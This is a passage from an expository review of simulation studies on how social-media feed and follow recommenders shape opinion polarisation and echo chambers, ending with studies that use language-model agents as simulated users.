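In the cascade model, a post reached the other community only if the right friends happened to reshare it. On most platforms, an algorithm also decides who sees a post, based on what each user has liked, shared or written before. This creates a feedback loop. A user who leans slightly to one side reacts more to posts from that side, so the feed recommender shows more of them. The user's opinion then moves towards those posts, and their next reactions favour that side even more. The other side's share of the user's attention shrinks, even if the user keeps all their ties.

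In simulations, this loop tends to preserve existing differences. Whether it also produces echo chambers depends on the network and the update rule, and the estimated effects range from barely detectable to a several-hundredfold increase.

### The loop on its own

De Marzo, Zaccaria and Castellano (2020), in *Emergence of polarization in a voter model with personalized information*, reduced the loop to a very simple form. Agents hold +1 or −1, at random to begin with. In each turn an agent copies a random neighbour with probability 1 − λ and its own personal recommender with probability λ. The recommender offers +1 with probability

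$$P = \frac{c^{\,n}}{1+c^{\,n}}$$

where n is the number of the agent's past turns that ended at +1 minus the number that ended at −1. The constant c sets how quickly the recommender learns. With c = 1.1, an agent whose record leans to one side by 10 turns gets that opinion back 72% of the time, and one whose record leans by 30 turns gets it back 95% of the time.

Without the recommender, chance alone eventually brings any finite population to consensus. In simulations of 500 agents who could all copy one another, a weak recommender sped up consensus, because once the population leaned to one side, most personal records leaned the same way. A stronger recommender prevented consensus in some runs, and a very strong one prevented it in all of them.

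Population size also affects whether agents reach consensus. In a small population, chance soon tips the average opinion to one side, and the recommenders come to favour that side. In a large population, the average hardly moves, and individual records diverge until some recommenders firmly favour +1 and others −1. De Marzo and colleagues derive a formula under which, with c = 1.01, consensus is guaranteed in populations of up to about 82,000 agents at λ = 0.2, but only up to about 215 at λ = 0.4.

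The division arises without separate communities, since every agent can copy every other. But this recommender only returns an agent's own history, which it keeps indefinitely, and has no posts to choose from. The same equations could describe people with strong habits and no recommender.

Sîrbu, Pedreschi and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithmic bias amplifies opinion fragmentation and polarization*, added a recommender to a bounded-confidence model. The recommender made agents more likely than chance to meet similar agents, which increased both fragmentation and polarisation.

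### The same filter on different networks

*Modelling opinion dynamics in the age of algorithmic personalisation* (Perra and Rocha, 2019) compares several filters on networks of 100,000 users, each holding opinion A or B. An active user posts its opinion to all its friends, then reads a timeline of up to 20 posts. It adopts A or B with a probability equal to that opinion's share of the timeline. Each filter fills the timeline from the posts that have built up since the user's last visit, either at random, oldest first, newest first, or with posts that match the user's current opinion first.

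The opinion-based filter can stop users who hold the majority opinion from switching, but it has little effect on those who hold the minority opinion. Suppose a feed has room for 20 of 25 waiting posts, of which 20 support B and five support A. A random filter shows about four A posts, so a user who holds B has a 20% chance of switching. The opinion-based filter shows that user only B posts, which reduces the chance to zero. It shows a user who holds A all five A posts and 15 B posts, which reduces the chance of switching from 80% to 75%.

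The simulations fit this calculation. When A and B started with equal shares, their overall shares stayed equal under every filter. When A started at 20%, the random and time-ordered filters left it there, but the opinion-based filter cut it to between 6% and 9% within 500 steps.

Perra and Rocha looked for echo chambers by counting neighbourhoods in which nearly all of a user's friends held the same opinion, and compared the count with the random starting state. Such neighbourhoods became much more common on networks with high clustering, where a user's friends tend to be friends with one another. When 20% of users started with opinion A, neighbourhoods dominated by A became about a hundred times as common on these networks. On a grid, where ties are local but friends don't know one another, the increase was about sixfold. Random networks without clustering formed few echo chambers, and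 networks with hubs formed fewer still, probably because hubs keep the minority opinion visible. These hubs update their opinions like everyone else, so the result may not hold for hubs that resist changing theirs.

Clustering also protected the minority. A kept about 9% of the population on clustered networks but only 6% on the random network without hubs.

Personalisation only partly explains the echo chambers, since they also formed on clustered networks under filters that ignored opinion. With timelines of five posts, the random and newest-first filters produced stronger echo chambers than the opinion-based filter, which sometimes over-represented the local minority. People who copy opinions within a small circle of mutual friends tend to form groups that agree, whichever filter is used.

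In another test, the platform replaced two in every 20 timeline posts with posts supporting A. On every network and with every filter, A grew from 20% to a majority within about 150 steps and to almost the entire population by step 500. The platform acted like the lone stubborn hub, except that everybody heard it, and it again produced agreement instead of division. When the platform replaced only one post in 20, the opinion-based filter slowed A's spread, especially on clustered networks, where like-minded neighbourhoods shielded their members from A.

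### A platform that tries to reduce disagreement

A platform might prefer to show people posts they agree with simply because arguments drive users away. Chitra and Musco (2019), in *Understanding Filter Bubbles and Polarization in Social Networks*, showed how this can divide a population under anchored averaging. Each user's original opinion $s_i$ has weight 1, and each tie has a weight $w_{ij}$:

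$$z_i(t+1) = \frac{s_i + \sum_j w_{ij}\, z_j(t)}{1 + \sum_j w_{ij}}$$

Once opinions settle, the platform changes the weights to minimise disagreement, the sum of $w_{ij}(z_i - z_j)^2$ over all ties. Opinions then settle again, and the cycle repeats. A higher weight means more of a friend's posts appear in the feed. The platform must keep each user's total weight the same, so it can't reduce disagreement by having people use it less. It must also keep the overall change in weights below a fraction ε of the original weights, measuring each as the square root of its sum of squares.

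Chitra and Musco applied this to 548 Twitter users who debated the 2013 Delhi assembly elections and 556 Reddit users who posted in the site's politics forum. They estimated users' opinions from the sentiment of their posts, then used the formula in reverse to approximate their original opinions. They measured polarisation as the sum of squared distances from the average opinion. At ε = 0.5, polarisation rose about 60-fold on the Twitter network and about 700-fold on the Reddit network.

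These increases are so large mainly because polarisation started close to zero. Variance cannot exceed 1 on a scale from −1 to +1, so it can grow 700-fold only if it starts at or below 1/700, which means a standard deviation of less than 0.04. The Reddit users in the model nearly agreed with one another before the platform intervened. Since averaging cannot create extremists, the platform only undoes the moderating effect of contact between users.

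Chitra and Musco call this starting point "fragile consensus". They prove that polarisation in random networks with two opposed communities follows the earlier formula for anchored agents, up to a constant factor. If every agent has a stubbornness of 1 and the two sides' original opinions are +1 and −1, agents with c ties to the other side settle at ±1/(1 + 2c).

| Ties to the other side (c) | Final opinions | Variance | Disagreement per agent |
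|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | ±0.05 | 0.002 | 0.05 |
| 5 | ±0.09 | 0.008 | 0.08 |
| 1 | ±0.33 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| 0 | ±1 | 1 | 0 |

Cutting c from 10 to 1 raises the variance almost 50-fold. It also raises disagreement, which the platform intended to reduce. The platform chooses weights that suit users' current opinions, but users then drift apart and disagree more across their remaining ties than before. This happened on the Reddit network at every ε below 0.7.

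The changes are somewhat larger than "small" suggests. In a network with q = 0.1, a platform could remove every tie between communities and spread the weight over the other ties at an ε of about 0.33, so ε = 0.5 is more than enough to separate the network completely. The simulated platform also has access to everyone's exact opinion, whereas a real one must infer opinions from behaviour.

Chitra and Musco's remedy adds a penalty to the platform's goal equal to 0.2 times the sum of the squared tie weights. The penalty discourages large weights on a few friends, so the platform spreads small changes over many ties. With the penalty, polarisation rose by at most 4% and disagreement by at most 5%, whatever the value of ε. The platform still loses some benefit, because the original algorithm had reduced disagreement on the Twitter network.

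*Modeling the Impact of Timeline Algorithms on Opinion Dynamics Using Low-rank Updates* (2024) applies the same update rule to a model closer to a real feed. It starts with how often a timeline displays each user's posts on each topic, then searches for small adjustments that reduce polarisation and disagreement.

### Which friends receive a post

Echo chambers can also form under a feed that hides posts from like-minded friends. In the model of Ferraz de Arruda, Cardoso and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling how social network algorithms can influence opinion polarization*, a random agent comes across content with a random position between −1 and +1 and may post it. In the main version, the algorithm delivers the post to each friend with probability

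$$P = \cos^2\!\left(\frac{\pi d}{2} + \varphi\right)$$

where d is the distance between the two friends' opinions. At φ = 0, the post always reaches friends who fully agree with the author and friends at the opposite extreme, but never those at a distance of 1. With φ close to 1.5 this reverses, and friends at a distance of about 1 receive nearly everything while the others receive almost nothing.

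A friend who receives the post shifts their opinion by 0.1, either towards the post's position or away from it, and is more likely to shift away if the post's position is far from their own. A friend who shifts away may also replace their tie to the author if the two differ in opinion by more than 1.

On random networks of about 1,000 agents with eight ties each, echo chambers formed only when φ was close to 1.5 and agents posted whatever they came across. When agents posted only content close to their own views, nearly the same feed produced consensus. The effect of the distribution rule therefore depends on what people choose to post.

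The formulas suggest a reason. Random posts are equally likely to move an agent's opinion up or down, except near the ends of the scale, so the feed affects only how often the opinion moves. Agents whose friends all agree with them receive almost no posts and stay where they are, while others keep moving until they too are among friends who agree with them.

Rewiring also helped create echo chambers. Without it, opinions often split into two camps, but agents had friends in both, so there were no echo chambers. The exception was a network of two almost separate communities, where 46% of 50 runs ended in echo chambers. This is close to the 50% expected if each community drifted to one side by chance.

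Users also filter what others see by reposting, which *Segregation Before Polarization* (2026) describes as a second filter on top of the recommender's. Using a later model with reposting, *Mechanistic interplay between information spreading and opinion polarization* (Oliveira, Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno, 2026) found that different posting behaviours can sustain polarisation or reverse it.

### Accounts that the platform boosts

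Some platforms boost particular accounts whatever their opinions. X, formerly Twitter, gives paying subscribers priority in replies and searches. *Echo chamber formation sharpened by priority users* (Ferraz de Arruda, Oliveira and Moreno, 2024) adds such accounts to a version of the previous model with one-way follows and 10,000 agents. All followers of a priority user receive its posts, regardless of the distribution rule. Priority users don't begin with more followers than others, so the platform makes them hubs only in how many people their posts reach.

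The measure of echo chambers combines each agent's opinion with the average opinion of the accounts it follows, then tests whether the result has two peaks. Priority on its own reduced echo chambers. In a setting that normally polarises (φ = 0.785), the measure fell as the share of priority users grew, and it fell faster when those users posted only content close to their own opinions. At this φ the algorithm delivers nothing between users whose opinions differ by 0.5, so priority probably helped by restoring contact between users with neighbouring opinions.

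Adding extremists reversed the effect. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues changed φ to 1.473, a value at which the population otherwise reaches consensus, and fixed some agents permanently at +1 or −1. Once these stubborn extremists made up 2.4% of the population, the other agents were about as likely to form echo chambers as not. If the platform also boosted the extremists, 1.9% was enough. Boosting reduces the number of extremists needed to divide the network, but most of the effect comes from their stubbornness.

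Both figures are far below the 24% to 40% at which polarisation peaked in Donkers and Ziegler's simulations. One likely reason is that Donkers and Ziegler stopped after 100 steps, whereas these runs lasted 100 million turns, or about 10,000 per agent, which gives a small minority much longer to influence everyone else. Agents here can also drop accounts that repel them. The percentages are therefore specific to this model and shouldn't be read as thresholds for a real platform.

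Stubborn centrists, whose opinions are fixed at 0, mostly failed to bring a polarised population together without priority, but with it they quickly moved the population towards consensus. In the preprint of the study, de Arruda, Oliveira and Moreno (2023) point out that centrists can't lose followers, because agents only drop accounts whose opinions are more than 1 away from their own, and nobody is that far from 0. Most ordinary agents end up following centrists and few others. The centrists therefore also become hubs in the usual sense of having many followers, which makes it harder to tell how much of the result comes from priority.

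### Where the effect is small

*The power of social networks and social media's filter bubble* (Chueca Del Cerro, 2024) models national identity in Catalonia on a scale from −1 (solely Spanish) to +1 (solely Catalan). The model has 2,500 agents with about 23 offline ties each, and 2,000 of them also have about 45 online ties each. When the filter is on, online agents first receive media information within 0.5 of their own position. When it is off, they are equally likely to receive supportive and contrary information. In both cases, friends can then pass on their own information.

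The outcome measure is the Gini coefficient, which here describes how unequal opinions are after adding 1 to each to make them positive. These are the averages of 100 runs that started from a bell curve around 0:

| Filter | Random ties | Ties mostly between similar agents |
|---|---|---|
| Off | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| On | 0.12 | 0.21 |

The filter raised the Gini coefficient by 0.04 on random networks and by 0.10 on like-minded ones. With starting opinions from a 2011 Catalan survey, the increases were 0.02 and 0.05. Chueca Del Cerro concludes that the filter and the initial network are both essential for polarisation to emerge. But a bell curve with the model's settings has a coefficient of about 0.23, so opinions ended up closer together than they began in all four cases in the table, and the filter mainly limited that convergence.

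Belkin and Madsen (2025), in *Recommender Systems Issue Polarization in Social Networks*, found that personalised recommendations caused a small but statistically significant increase in polarisation. Their simulated users revised their beliefs by Bayes' rule, as probability theory prescribes, so the effect doesn't require biased reasoning. Enough simulation runs can make almost any difference significant, so the small size of the effect is more informative than its significance. In a second study, giving users a preference for novelty had no significant effect on polarisation, although many people would expect it to counteract personalisation.

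In a simulation of news readers, diversity did not fall when a recommender chose the items, but readers' opinions stayed closer to their original views than when they picked items at random. The filter in the Catalan model also slowed changes in opinion.

### Why the estimates differ so much

Whether a feed creates echo chambers depends largely on how much of what people hear comes through it. Suppose two equal groups start with opinions +s and −s. A feed that shows only an agent's own side supplies a share f of what the agent hears, and the rest comes evenly from both groups, so the other side supplies q = (1 − f)/2. Under anchored averaging with a weight of 0.8 on others, the groups settle at ±0.20s without the feed, ±0.22s at f = 0.1 and ±0.71s at f = 0.9. A feed can also widen exposure, as a high discovery rate did for moderates in Donkers and Ziegler's simulations.

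The update rule determines whether a modest change in f can have a sudden effect. Under anchored averaging, raising f from 0.3 to 0.5 moves the groups from ±0.26s to ±0.33s. Under reinforcement with K = 3 and a = 1, opposed camps cannot exist at f = 0.3, but at f = 0.5 they can last at ±1.29. A study comparing the same two feeds could therefore report a slight effect or a complete change of outcome, depending on the update rule.

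A feed's effect also depends on whether it filters friends' posts or only outside information. In Chueca Del Cerro's model, agents can still hear opposing views from friends, so the filter has a large effect only if those friends are mostly like-minded too. In Chitra and Musco's model, the platform controls how much users hear from each friend, so it can isolate people even if their friends hold a wide range of views.

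## Do recommendations of whom to follow divide the network?

In simulations, recommendations of whom to follow can divide a network, sometimes without using any information about opinions. But the outcome depends at least as much on which accounts users unfollow and on how closely opinions already match communities. A feed recommender changes how much users hear from the accounts they follow, while a follow recommender changes which accounts they follow, so its effects remain even if the platform later shows every post in chronological order.

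### Shared contacts, shared opinions and limited attention

Platforms mostly suggest people who share contacts or seem to share interests with the user. Dantas Franco, Couto and colleagues (2026) point out in *Combining opinion and structural similarity in link recommendations to counter extreme polarization* that Meta, X and LinkedIn explain their suggestions in roughly these terms. Recommendation by shared contacts closes triangles. If A knows H and H knows C, the platform suggests C to A. Recommendation by shared opinion suggests people with similar views, wherever they are in the network. When friends already agree with one another, the two methods suggest many of the same people.

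Like Cinus and colleagues, Dantas Franco and colleagues account for limited attention by making each agent drop an old tie, here chosen at random, whenever it gains a new one, so each recommendation replaces an existing tie.

Replacing an old tie with a recommended one can mix communities as well as separate them. In the six-agent network from the first section, A knows H and B, and shares one contact, H, with both C and D. A recommender that counts shared contacts has to suggest C or D, because A already knows everyone in its own community. Whichever old tie A drops, the number of crossing ties rises from two to three and the modularity falls from 0.25 to 0.12.

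Something similar happens in large communities where most members don't know one another. Suppose two equal communities have mixing q, and the platform suggests a random friend of a friend. The suggestion leads to the other community if exactly one of the two steps crosses between communities, which has probability 2q(1 − q). At q = 0.1 this is 0.18, so new ties cross almost twice as often as old ones. If users drop ties at random, the communities gradually blend.

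A platform that strongly favours candidates with many shared contacts is more likely to suggest people from the user's own community. The last column below assumes that the chance of a suggestion grows with the square of the number of shared contacts, and that these numbers stay close to their averages.

| Current mixing q | Share of new ties that cross, random friends of friends | Share of new ties that cross, squared preference |
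|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| 0.2 | 0.32 | 0.18 |
| 0.3 | 0.42 | 0.34 |

Separation grows only if new ties cross between communities less often than existing ones do. Under the squared preference, this happens when q is below about 0.23. So if users drop ties at random, the same recommender deepens a division that is already clear but dissolves a faint one.

### Unfollowing over disagreement

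Real users probably don't drop ties at random. In *Social Influence and Unfollowing Accelerate the Emergence of Echo Chambers*, Sasahara, Chen and colleagues (2019) tested how much the recommender still matters when people unfollow accounts they disagree with. They simulated 100 agents with 400 follows between them and opinions ranging from −1 to +1. Each agent saw the ten latest posts from the accounts it followed and moved its opinion towards the average of the posts within 0.4 of its own view. With a set probability, it also unfollowed an account that had shared a post outside this range and followed a new account.

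Sasahara and colleagues compared three ways for an agent to choose a new account to follow: picking one at random, picking someone whose message had been reposted, or following a recommended agent who had recently posted something within the bound. All three produced a similar number and spread of opinion clusters, each closed off from the others. With the recommender, the clusters formed more than twice as fast.

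Random choice works in this model because agents keep searching. At the start, about 36% of randomly chosen accounts have opinions within the bound, and about half do once the population has split into two equal camps. An agent that drops unsuitable accounts therefore needs two or three attempts on average to find one it will keep, and a recommender lets it skip the failed attempts.

How agents chose whom to follow did affect the shape of the network. Following agents whose posts had been reposted doubled the number of closed triangles compared with choosing at random, so agents were more likely to hear the same opinion from several sources. It also created hubs, because agents whose posts were widely shared gained the most followers. Unlike the stubborn hubs in earlier sections, these hubs changed their opinions by the same rule as everyone else.

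Sasahara and colleagues also fitted the model to retweets among 18,470 Twitter users before the 2010 US midterm elections. The simulated network had a realistic share of closed triangles. But they stopped the simulation once it was as segregated as the data, which guaranteed the match in segregation. If the simulation had continued, it would have cut every tie between the camps, whereas the real users had kept some. Simulated users also chose new accounts at random, so the test provides no evidence about recommenders.

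Musco, Lechowicz and Bhalla (2023), in *Theoretical Models for Opinion Polarization via Local Edge Dynamics*, reached a different conclusion under anchored averaging. In their model, the probability of dropping a tie is proportional to the squared difference between the opinions of the two people it connects, and new ties go to random friends of friends. Together, these rules made the network highly polarised. When Musco and colleagues replaced either rule with random choice, the network did not polarise much.

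The calculation above is consistent with the finding that recommending friends of friends is harmless when users unfollow at random. Why selective unfollowing was not enough here, when it was for Sasahara and colleagues, is harder to explain. One likely reason is that averaging pulls everyone's opinions close together at first. Current opinions then say little about the original ones, so an agent that drops the neighbour whose opinion is furthest from its own may well lose someone from its own side. Under bounded confidence, opinions form distinct clusters, so it is much clearer which neighbours are on the other side.

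The disagreement may also be about how long polarisation takes. Musco and colleagues leave open whether unfollowing alone would eventually polarise the network but take exponentially long to do so. If so, the recommender speeds up polarisation enough for it to appear in practice, when otherwise it never would. The recommender has this effect only in fairly sparse networks, because in a very dense one almost everybody is a friend of a friend.

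Musco and colleagues usually protected about 5% of the ties from deletion, to represent ties to family members and co-workers. Without these protected ties, the network tended to break into disconnected groups. The final network depended little on the starting one. In a 2026 simulation with language-model agents, rewiring could also erase the effect of the starting network.

### When the starting network matters

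Cinus and colleagues, by contrast, found that the starting network largely determines whether a recommender has any effect. They generated LFR networks of 400 agents and about 5,500 ties, in which they could set homophily and community separation independently. *Polarisation and Influence in Online Social Networks* (Mihaila, 2026), a bachelor's thesis that reuses this design, explains how the homophily setting works. Each community draws an opinion at random, and each member then adopts that opinion with a chosen probability or otherwise draws its own.

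Cinus and colleagues compared four recommenders, including Personalized PageRank and one based on the Jaccard index, and ran every setting 500 times. They used two opinion models, bounded confidence and an "epistemological" model in which agents revise beliefs in response to evidence. Under both, recommendations increased echo chambers when initial homophily was high and the communities were not yet separate. In already divided networks, recommendations had a negligible effect or reduced echo chambers.

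A rough calculation shows why both conditions matter. Suppose there are many communities and each agent adopts its community's opinion with probability 0.8. The correlation between the opinions of two tied agents is then about 0.8² × (1 − q), which is 0.06 at q = 0.9 and 0.58 at q = 0.1. A recommender that moves ties inside communities can therefore create strong echo chambers even if nobody changes their mind. But if the network starts at q = 0.1, the correlation can rise only from about 0.58 to 0.64. And if agents adopt their community's opinion with a probability of only 0.2, the maximum correlation is about 0.04.

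The reversal in divided networks may have the same cause as in the six-agent example. Once agents have ties to most of their own community, a recommender has few other members of it left to suggest.

Unfollowing by opinion made a large difference here too. With Personalized PageRank, bounded confidence, high homophily and low separation, the neighbour correlation rose from 0.08 to 0.76 when agents unfollowed by opinion. Personalized PageRank simulates a random walk that starts at the agent receiving the recommendation, follows random ties and occasionally jumps back to the start. It then suggests the agents visited most. It uses no information about opinions, so much of the rise is probably due to the unfollowing, although the recommender may have helped agents find replacements from their own side.

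The recommenders differed on the random walk controversy score, which measures how often a random walk reaches a hub on the side where it began. The Jaccard index divides the number of contacts two agents share by the number that either of them has:

$$J(u,v) = \frac{|N_u \cap N_v|}{|N_u \cup N_v|}$$

where $N_u$ is the set of u's contacts. Suppose a user has ten contacts. A hub with 200 contacts shares eight of them, and an ordinary agent with 12 contacts shares five. The hub scores 8/202, or 0.04, and the ordinary agent 5/17, or 0.29, so a Jaccard recommender suggests the ordinary agent. A walker who takes two steps from the user is likelier to land on the hub, because more of the user's contacts lead there.

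Recommenders based on random walks tend to add ties to hubs, which shortens the random walks used to compute the controversy score. A walk that reaches a nearby hub in two steps has had little chance to cross to the other side. Jaccard suggestions mostly connect ordinary agents in the same circle, so a walk may take longer to reach a hub. Two recommenders can therefore have the same effect on what agents hear from their neighbours but different effects on the controversy score.

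Cinus and colleagues use μ for separation, but not consistently, and Mihaila reads it as mixing instead. The main result makes sense only if μ means separation. If μ meant mixing, recommenders would increase echo chambers most in networks with strong homophily and separate communities. But those networks already contain echo chambers, and Cinus and colleagues found that recommenders add almost nothing there.

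In *Auditing the Effect of Social Network Recommendations on Polarization*, Ramaciotti Morales and Cointet (2021) also found mixed results, in their case on real Twitter networks under plain averaging. Some recommendation principles increased polarisation and others reduced it.

### Combining the two kinds of recommendation

In *Link recommendation algorithms and dynamics of polarization in online social networks*, Santos, Lelkes and Levin (2021) found that a preference for people with many shared contacts produces networks in which opinions easily polarise. They call the result "inadvertent echo chambers", because nobody in the model is trying to avoid disagreement. Some of their simulations included both agents who move towards the other side after contact with it and agents who move away. In those simulations, ties between agents with few shared contacts moderated opinions.

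Dantas Franco and colleagues built a recommender that can shift gradually from one principle to the other. The probability that it suggests agent j to agent i is

$$P_{ij} = \rho H_{ij} + (1-\rho) S_{ij}$$

Here $H_{ij}$ is proportional to $|x_i - x_j|^{-\beta}$, so it is larger for similar opinions, and $S_{ij}$ is proportional to the number of shared contacts raised to the power η. A little noise in both gives even unlikely candidates some chance. The weight ρ runs from 0 (only shared contacts, as in the model of Santos and colleagues) to 1 (only opinions). The exponents β and η set how strongly the recommender favours the most similar candidates.

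In every round, each agent accepts one suggestion and drops a random tie. All agents then update their opinions by a reinforcement rule:

$$x_i(t+1) = 0.99\,x_i(t) + 0.1 \times \text{average of } \tanh(0.3\,x_j(t))$$

The average is over agent i's neighbours, and opinions can approach −10 or +10. The rule settles at the same opinions as the earlier reinforcement equation with K = 10 and a = 0.3, so Ka = 3. Dantas Franco and colleagues write that, at these settings, any connected network with fixed or randomly rewired ties ends in one-sided consensus. That claim is too strong for fixed ties, because two communities that start on opposite sides can stay there if q is below 0.27. It reasonably describes the randomly rewired networks, which are the relevant comparison for a recommender.

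When the exponents were equal and high enough, polarisation appeared at every ρ. When opinions had the larger weight, it appeared suddenly at an exponent of about 1. When shared contacts had the larger weight, it required an exponent clearly above 1. Judging by the first table in this section, the reason may be that at η = 1 a candidate's chance of being recommended is proportional to the number of shared contacts. This amounts to recommending a random friend of a friend, which makes communities blend.

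The two principles also divided the network differently. Strong preferences for similar opinions produced two disconnected groups of roughly equal size, whereas strong preferences for shared contacts produced one tightly connected majority and many small opposing groups. The standard deviation of opinions was lower with shared contacts, partly because one side dominated. Two equal camps at +x and −x have a standard deviation of x, but a 90–10 split between the same opinions reduces it to 0.6x.

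Veider, Jäger and Tang (2026), in *How Recommendation Algorithms Shape Social Networks*, observed similar fragmentation under a very different update rule. Their agents hold one of two opinions and either copy a random neighbour or move a tie to someone who agrees with them. The new contact can be anyone in the network in one version, but must be a friend of a friend in the other. The simulations used 100 agents with an average of four ties each, and 500 runs per setting. Choosing from the whole network led to two large blocs when agents moved ties often. Choosing only from friends of friends led to many small echo chambers and isolated agents. In clustered small-world networks, the most common echo chamber size was only about 8% of the population.

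Under this restriction, an agent that loses its last tie has no friends of friends, so it can't find others or be found by them. Higher average degrees reduced the number of echo chambers, and most people on real platforms have far more than four contacts. The small fragments may therefore partly result from very sparse networks.

### A little weight on shared contacts

Although shared contacts can fragment a network, Dantas Franco and colleagues found that a weak preference for them can hold together a network that opinions would otherwise split. The table's calculation extends to this case. Suppose suggestions based on opinion never cross between two equal camps, and suggestions based on shared contacts are random friends of friends (η = 1). The share of new ties that cross is then

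$$(1-\rho) \times 2q(1-q)$$

When few ties cross, this is close to 2(1 − ρ)q, so crossing ties multiply if ρ is below 0.5 and die out if it is above 0.5. They can multiply because each one turns more people on the other side into friends of friends. This agrees with the simulations at η = 1, where networks stayed connected when shared contacts had the larger weight and broke apart when ρ was close to 1.

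Dantas Franco and colleagues then kept β high and lowered η below 1. For ρ below 0.5, the population reached consensus on one side. Between about 0.5 and 0.75, both opinions persisted in two connected communities, and the mean absolute opinion was at its lowest. Above 0.75, the communities drew apart and opinions became more extreme again.

The earlier reinforcement formula reproduces this pattern if one treats suggestions based on shared contacts as completely random, which they are at η = 0. Half of those suggestions cross between the camps, so the mixing settles at q = (1 − ρ)/2. Opposed camps can withstand a shared drift only if q is below 0.27, which requires ρ above about 0.47. The camps then settle at ±4.3 for ρ = 0.5, ±7.3 for ρ = 0.75 and ±9.9 for ρ = 1. If ρ is below the limit, everybody ends up on the same side, at 9.9 from neutral.

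Some of the benefit that Dantas Franco and colleagues attribute to shared contacts may come from almost random suggestions. The mean absolute opinion was lowest for η below 0.4, and even at 0.4 a candidate with four shared contacts is only 1.7 times as likely to appear as a candidate with one. Recommending friends of friends might still have a practical advantage, since users are more likely to accept them than strangers. The model can't show this, because its agents accept every suggestion.

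### Which divides first, the network or opinions?

A network can separate before or after its members' opinions divide, even if the final state is the same. In *Segregation Before Polarization*, Junning Zhao, Kazutoshi Sasahara and Yu Chen studied this order by simulating 500 agents who each followed about 15 others. Agents read posts from the accounts they follow and ten recommended posts, and move their opinions towards the average of all posts within 0.45 of their own. They may also unfollow an account whose post was outside this range and follow one whose recommended post was within it.

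One recommender picks recent posts by the agents who share the most contacts with the user, and the other picks the posts closest to the user's opinion. With either recommender, agents in the simulations only follow authors they agree with, so even the one based on shared contacts creates ties between like-minded agents. The study covered 1,024 combinations of settings, with 36 runs each.

To describe the order of events, Zhao and colleagues define a pathway index:

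$$I_w = \int I_h \, dI_p$$

$I_h$ measures how far ties connect agents whose opinions are within the confidence bound of each other, from 0 for the random starting network to 1 when all ties do. $I_p$ measures how far opinions across the whole population have separated into clusters, also from 0 to 1. The index is 1 if the ties are sorted first, because $I_h$ is already 1 while opinions divide, and 0 if opinions divide first. Zhao and colleagues put the boundary between the two cases at 0.6, where few runs fell.

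When influence and rewiring were about equally strong, opinion-based recommendation tended to separate the network before opinions divided. With recommendation by shared contacts, opinions tended to divide first. In some runs where influence was much stronger than rewiring, however, opinion-based recommendation shifted the index towards opinions dividing first.

Opinion-based recommendation probably has this effect because it slows opinion change more than rewiring. At the start, about 40% of random posts are within the bound, or six of the 15 from followed accounts. The ten posts closest to the agent's opinion add almost no pull, but they count towards the average. The agent therefore moves only about 6/16 as far as the six posts alone would move it. Meanwhile, it still sees posts it disagrees with from accounts it follows, and has plenty of like-minded authors to replace those accounts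 with.

The index has two problems. $I_h$ also reaches 1 when the whole population agrees, so a high value does not always mean the network has separated into groups. Under the printed formula, a run that ends in consensus also can't score high, because any fall in $I_p$ cancels an earlier rise. Zhao and colleagues report many such runs with high scores, so they presumably calculated the index differently.

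Reposting had its largest effect in the runs with a high index. These runs almost always ended in consensus without reposting, but a substantial share ended in separate camps with it. Reposts can carry opinions further than direct contact does, but they also give agents more reasons to unfollow. For example, an agent at 0 may follow one at 0.3 who reposts a message at 0.6. The message is within the bound for the agent who reposts it but outside the bound for the agent who reads it. In the high-index runs, reposting increased the number of replaced ties by 34%.

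High-index runs also ended with more closed triangles than low-index runs, with 123% more under opinion-based recommendation and 17% more under recommendation by shared contacts. Among high-index runs, opinion-based recommendation produced 7% more triangles than recommendation by shared contacts, although the latter creates triangles directly.

From these results, Zhao and colleagues derive advice on timing:

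- Early in a debate, a platform should recommend varied posts that are still within users' confidence bounds, and make reposts less visible.
- While echo chambers are forming, it should recommend by shared contacts if opinions are dividing first. If the network is separating first, it should combine opinion-based recommendation with more reposting, so that several camps form instead of two.
- Once the network has become rigid, it should recommend by shared contacts to bring in new connections.

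The simulations don't test this advice, because each run used the same recommender throughout. The early-stage recommendation also differs from the algorithm in the experiments, which selected the closest posts available without regard to variety. Zhao and colleagues suggest that platforms use the pathway index to decide when to intervene, but they acknowledge that it can currently be calculated only after the network has stopped changing.

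## Do simulations with language-model agents agree?

In nearly all the simulations so far, including Donkers and Ziegler's, an equation determines how agents change their opinions. Other researchers have a language model play every user. They give the model a description of a person and a few posts, then ask it what that person would write, share or believe next.

In these simulations, agents who mostly hear or choose similar agents end up in like-minded clusters, as the equations predict. Results on whether opinions also move further apart differ from the equations' predictions and from one simulation to another.

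Simulations with language-model agents can test changes that an equation can't easily represent, such as hiding users' biographies or promoting posts that show empathy. Researchers can calculate from the reinforcement equation that opposed camps need Ka(1 − 2q) above 1, but they can't inspect a language model's update rule, so they can only change something, rerun the simulation and compare the results. The agents give reasons for their changes in opinion, but those reasons may not be what produced the changes.

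### The same test on three networks

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding Echo Chambers*, compared language-model agents with two equations, bounded confidence and Friedkin and Johnsen's anchored averaging. The 50 agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, and differed in age, gender, education and personality. On each of 30 simulated days, an agent read the opinions of some of its neighbours, but only those within 2 points of its own on a scale from −2 to +2. It then summarised the day's conversations, added them to a longer-term memory, and wrote down its new opinion in words and as a number. In one example, an agent discussing euthanasia came to reject it moderately by day 3 and strongly by day 8.

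The table shows how much each measure changed over the simulation. Disagreement is half the average squared difference between an agent's opinion and its neighbours' opinions.

| Network | Agents | Variance | Disagreement | Neighbour correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small-world | Anchored averaging | −0.240 | −0.285 | +0.576 |
| Small-world | Bounded confidence | −0.219 | −0.254 | +0.418 |
| Small-world | Language model | +0.584 | −0.185 | +0.400 |
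| Scale-free | Anchored averaging | −0.227 | −0.258 | +0.447 |
| Scale-free | Bounded confidence | +0.238 | +0.147 | +0.194 |
| Scale-free | Language model | +0.584 | −0.471 | +0.670 |
| Random | Anchored averaging | −0.221 | −0.177 | +0.209 |
| Random | Bounded confidence | +0.002 | −0.003 | +0.029 |
| Random | Language model | +0.936 | +0.164 | +0.486 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that language-model agents formed echo chambers on the small-world and scale-free networks but not on the random one. On the random network, like-minded clusters were smaller and more numerous, and the agents disagreed more with their neighbours at the end than at the start.

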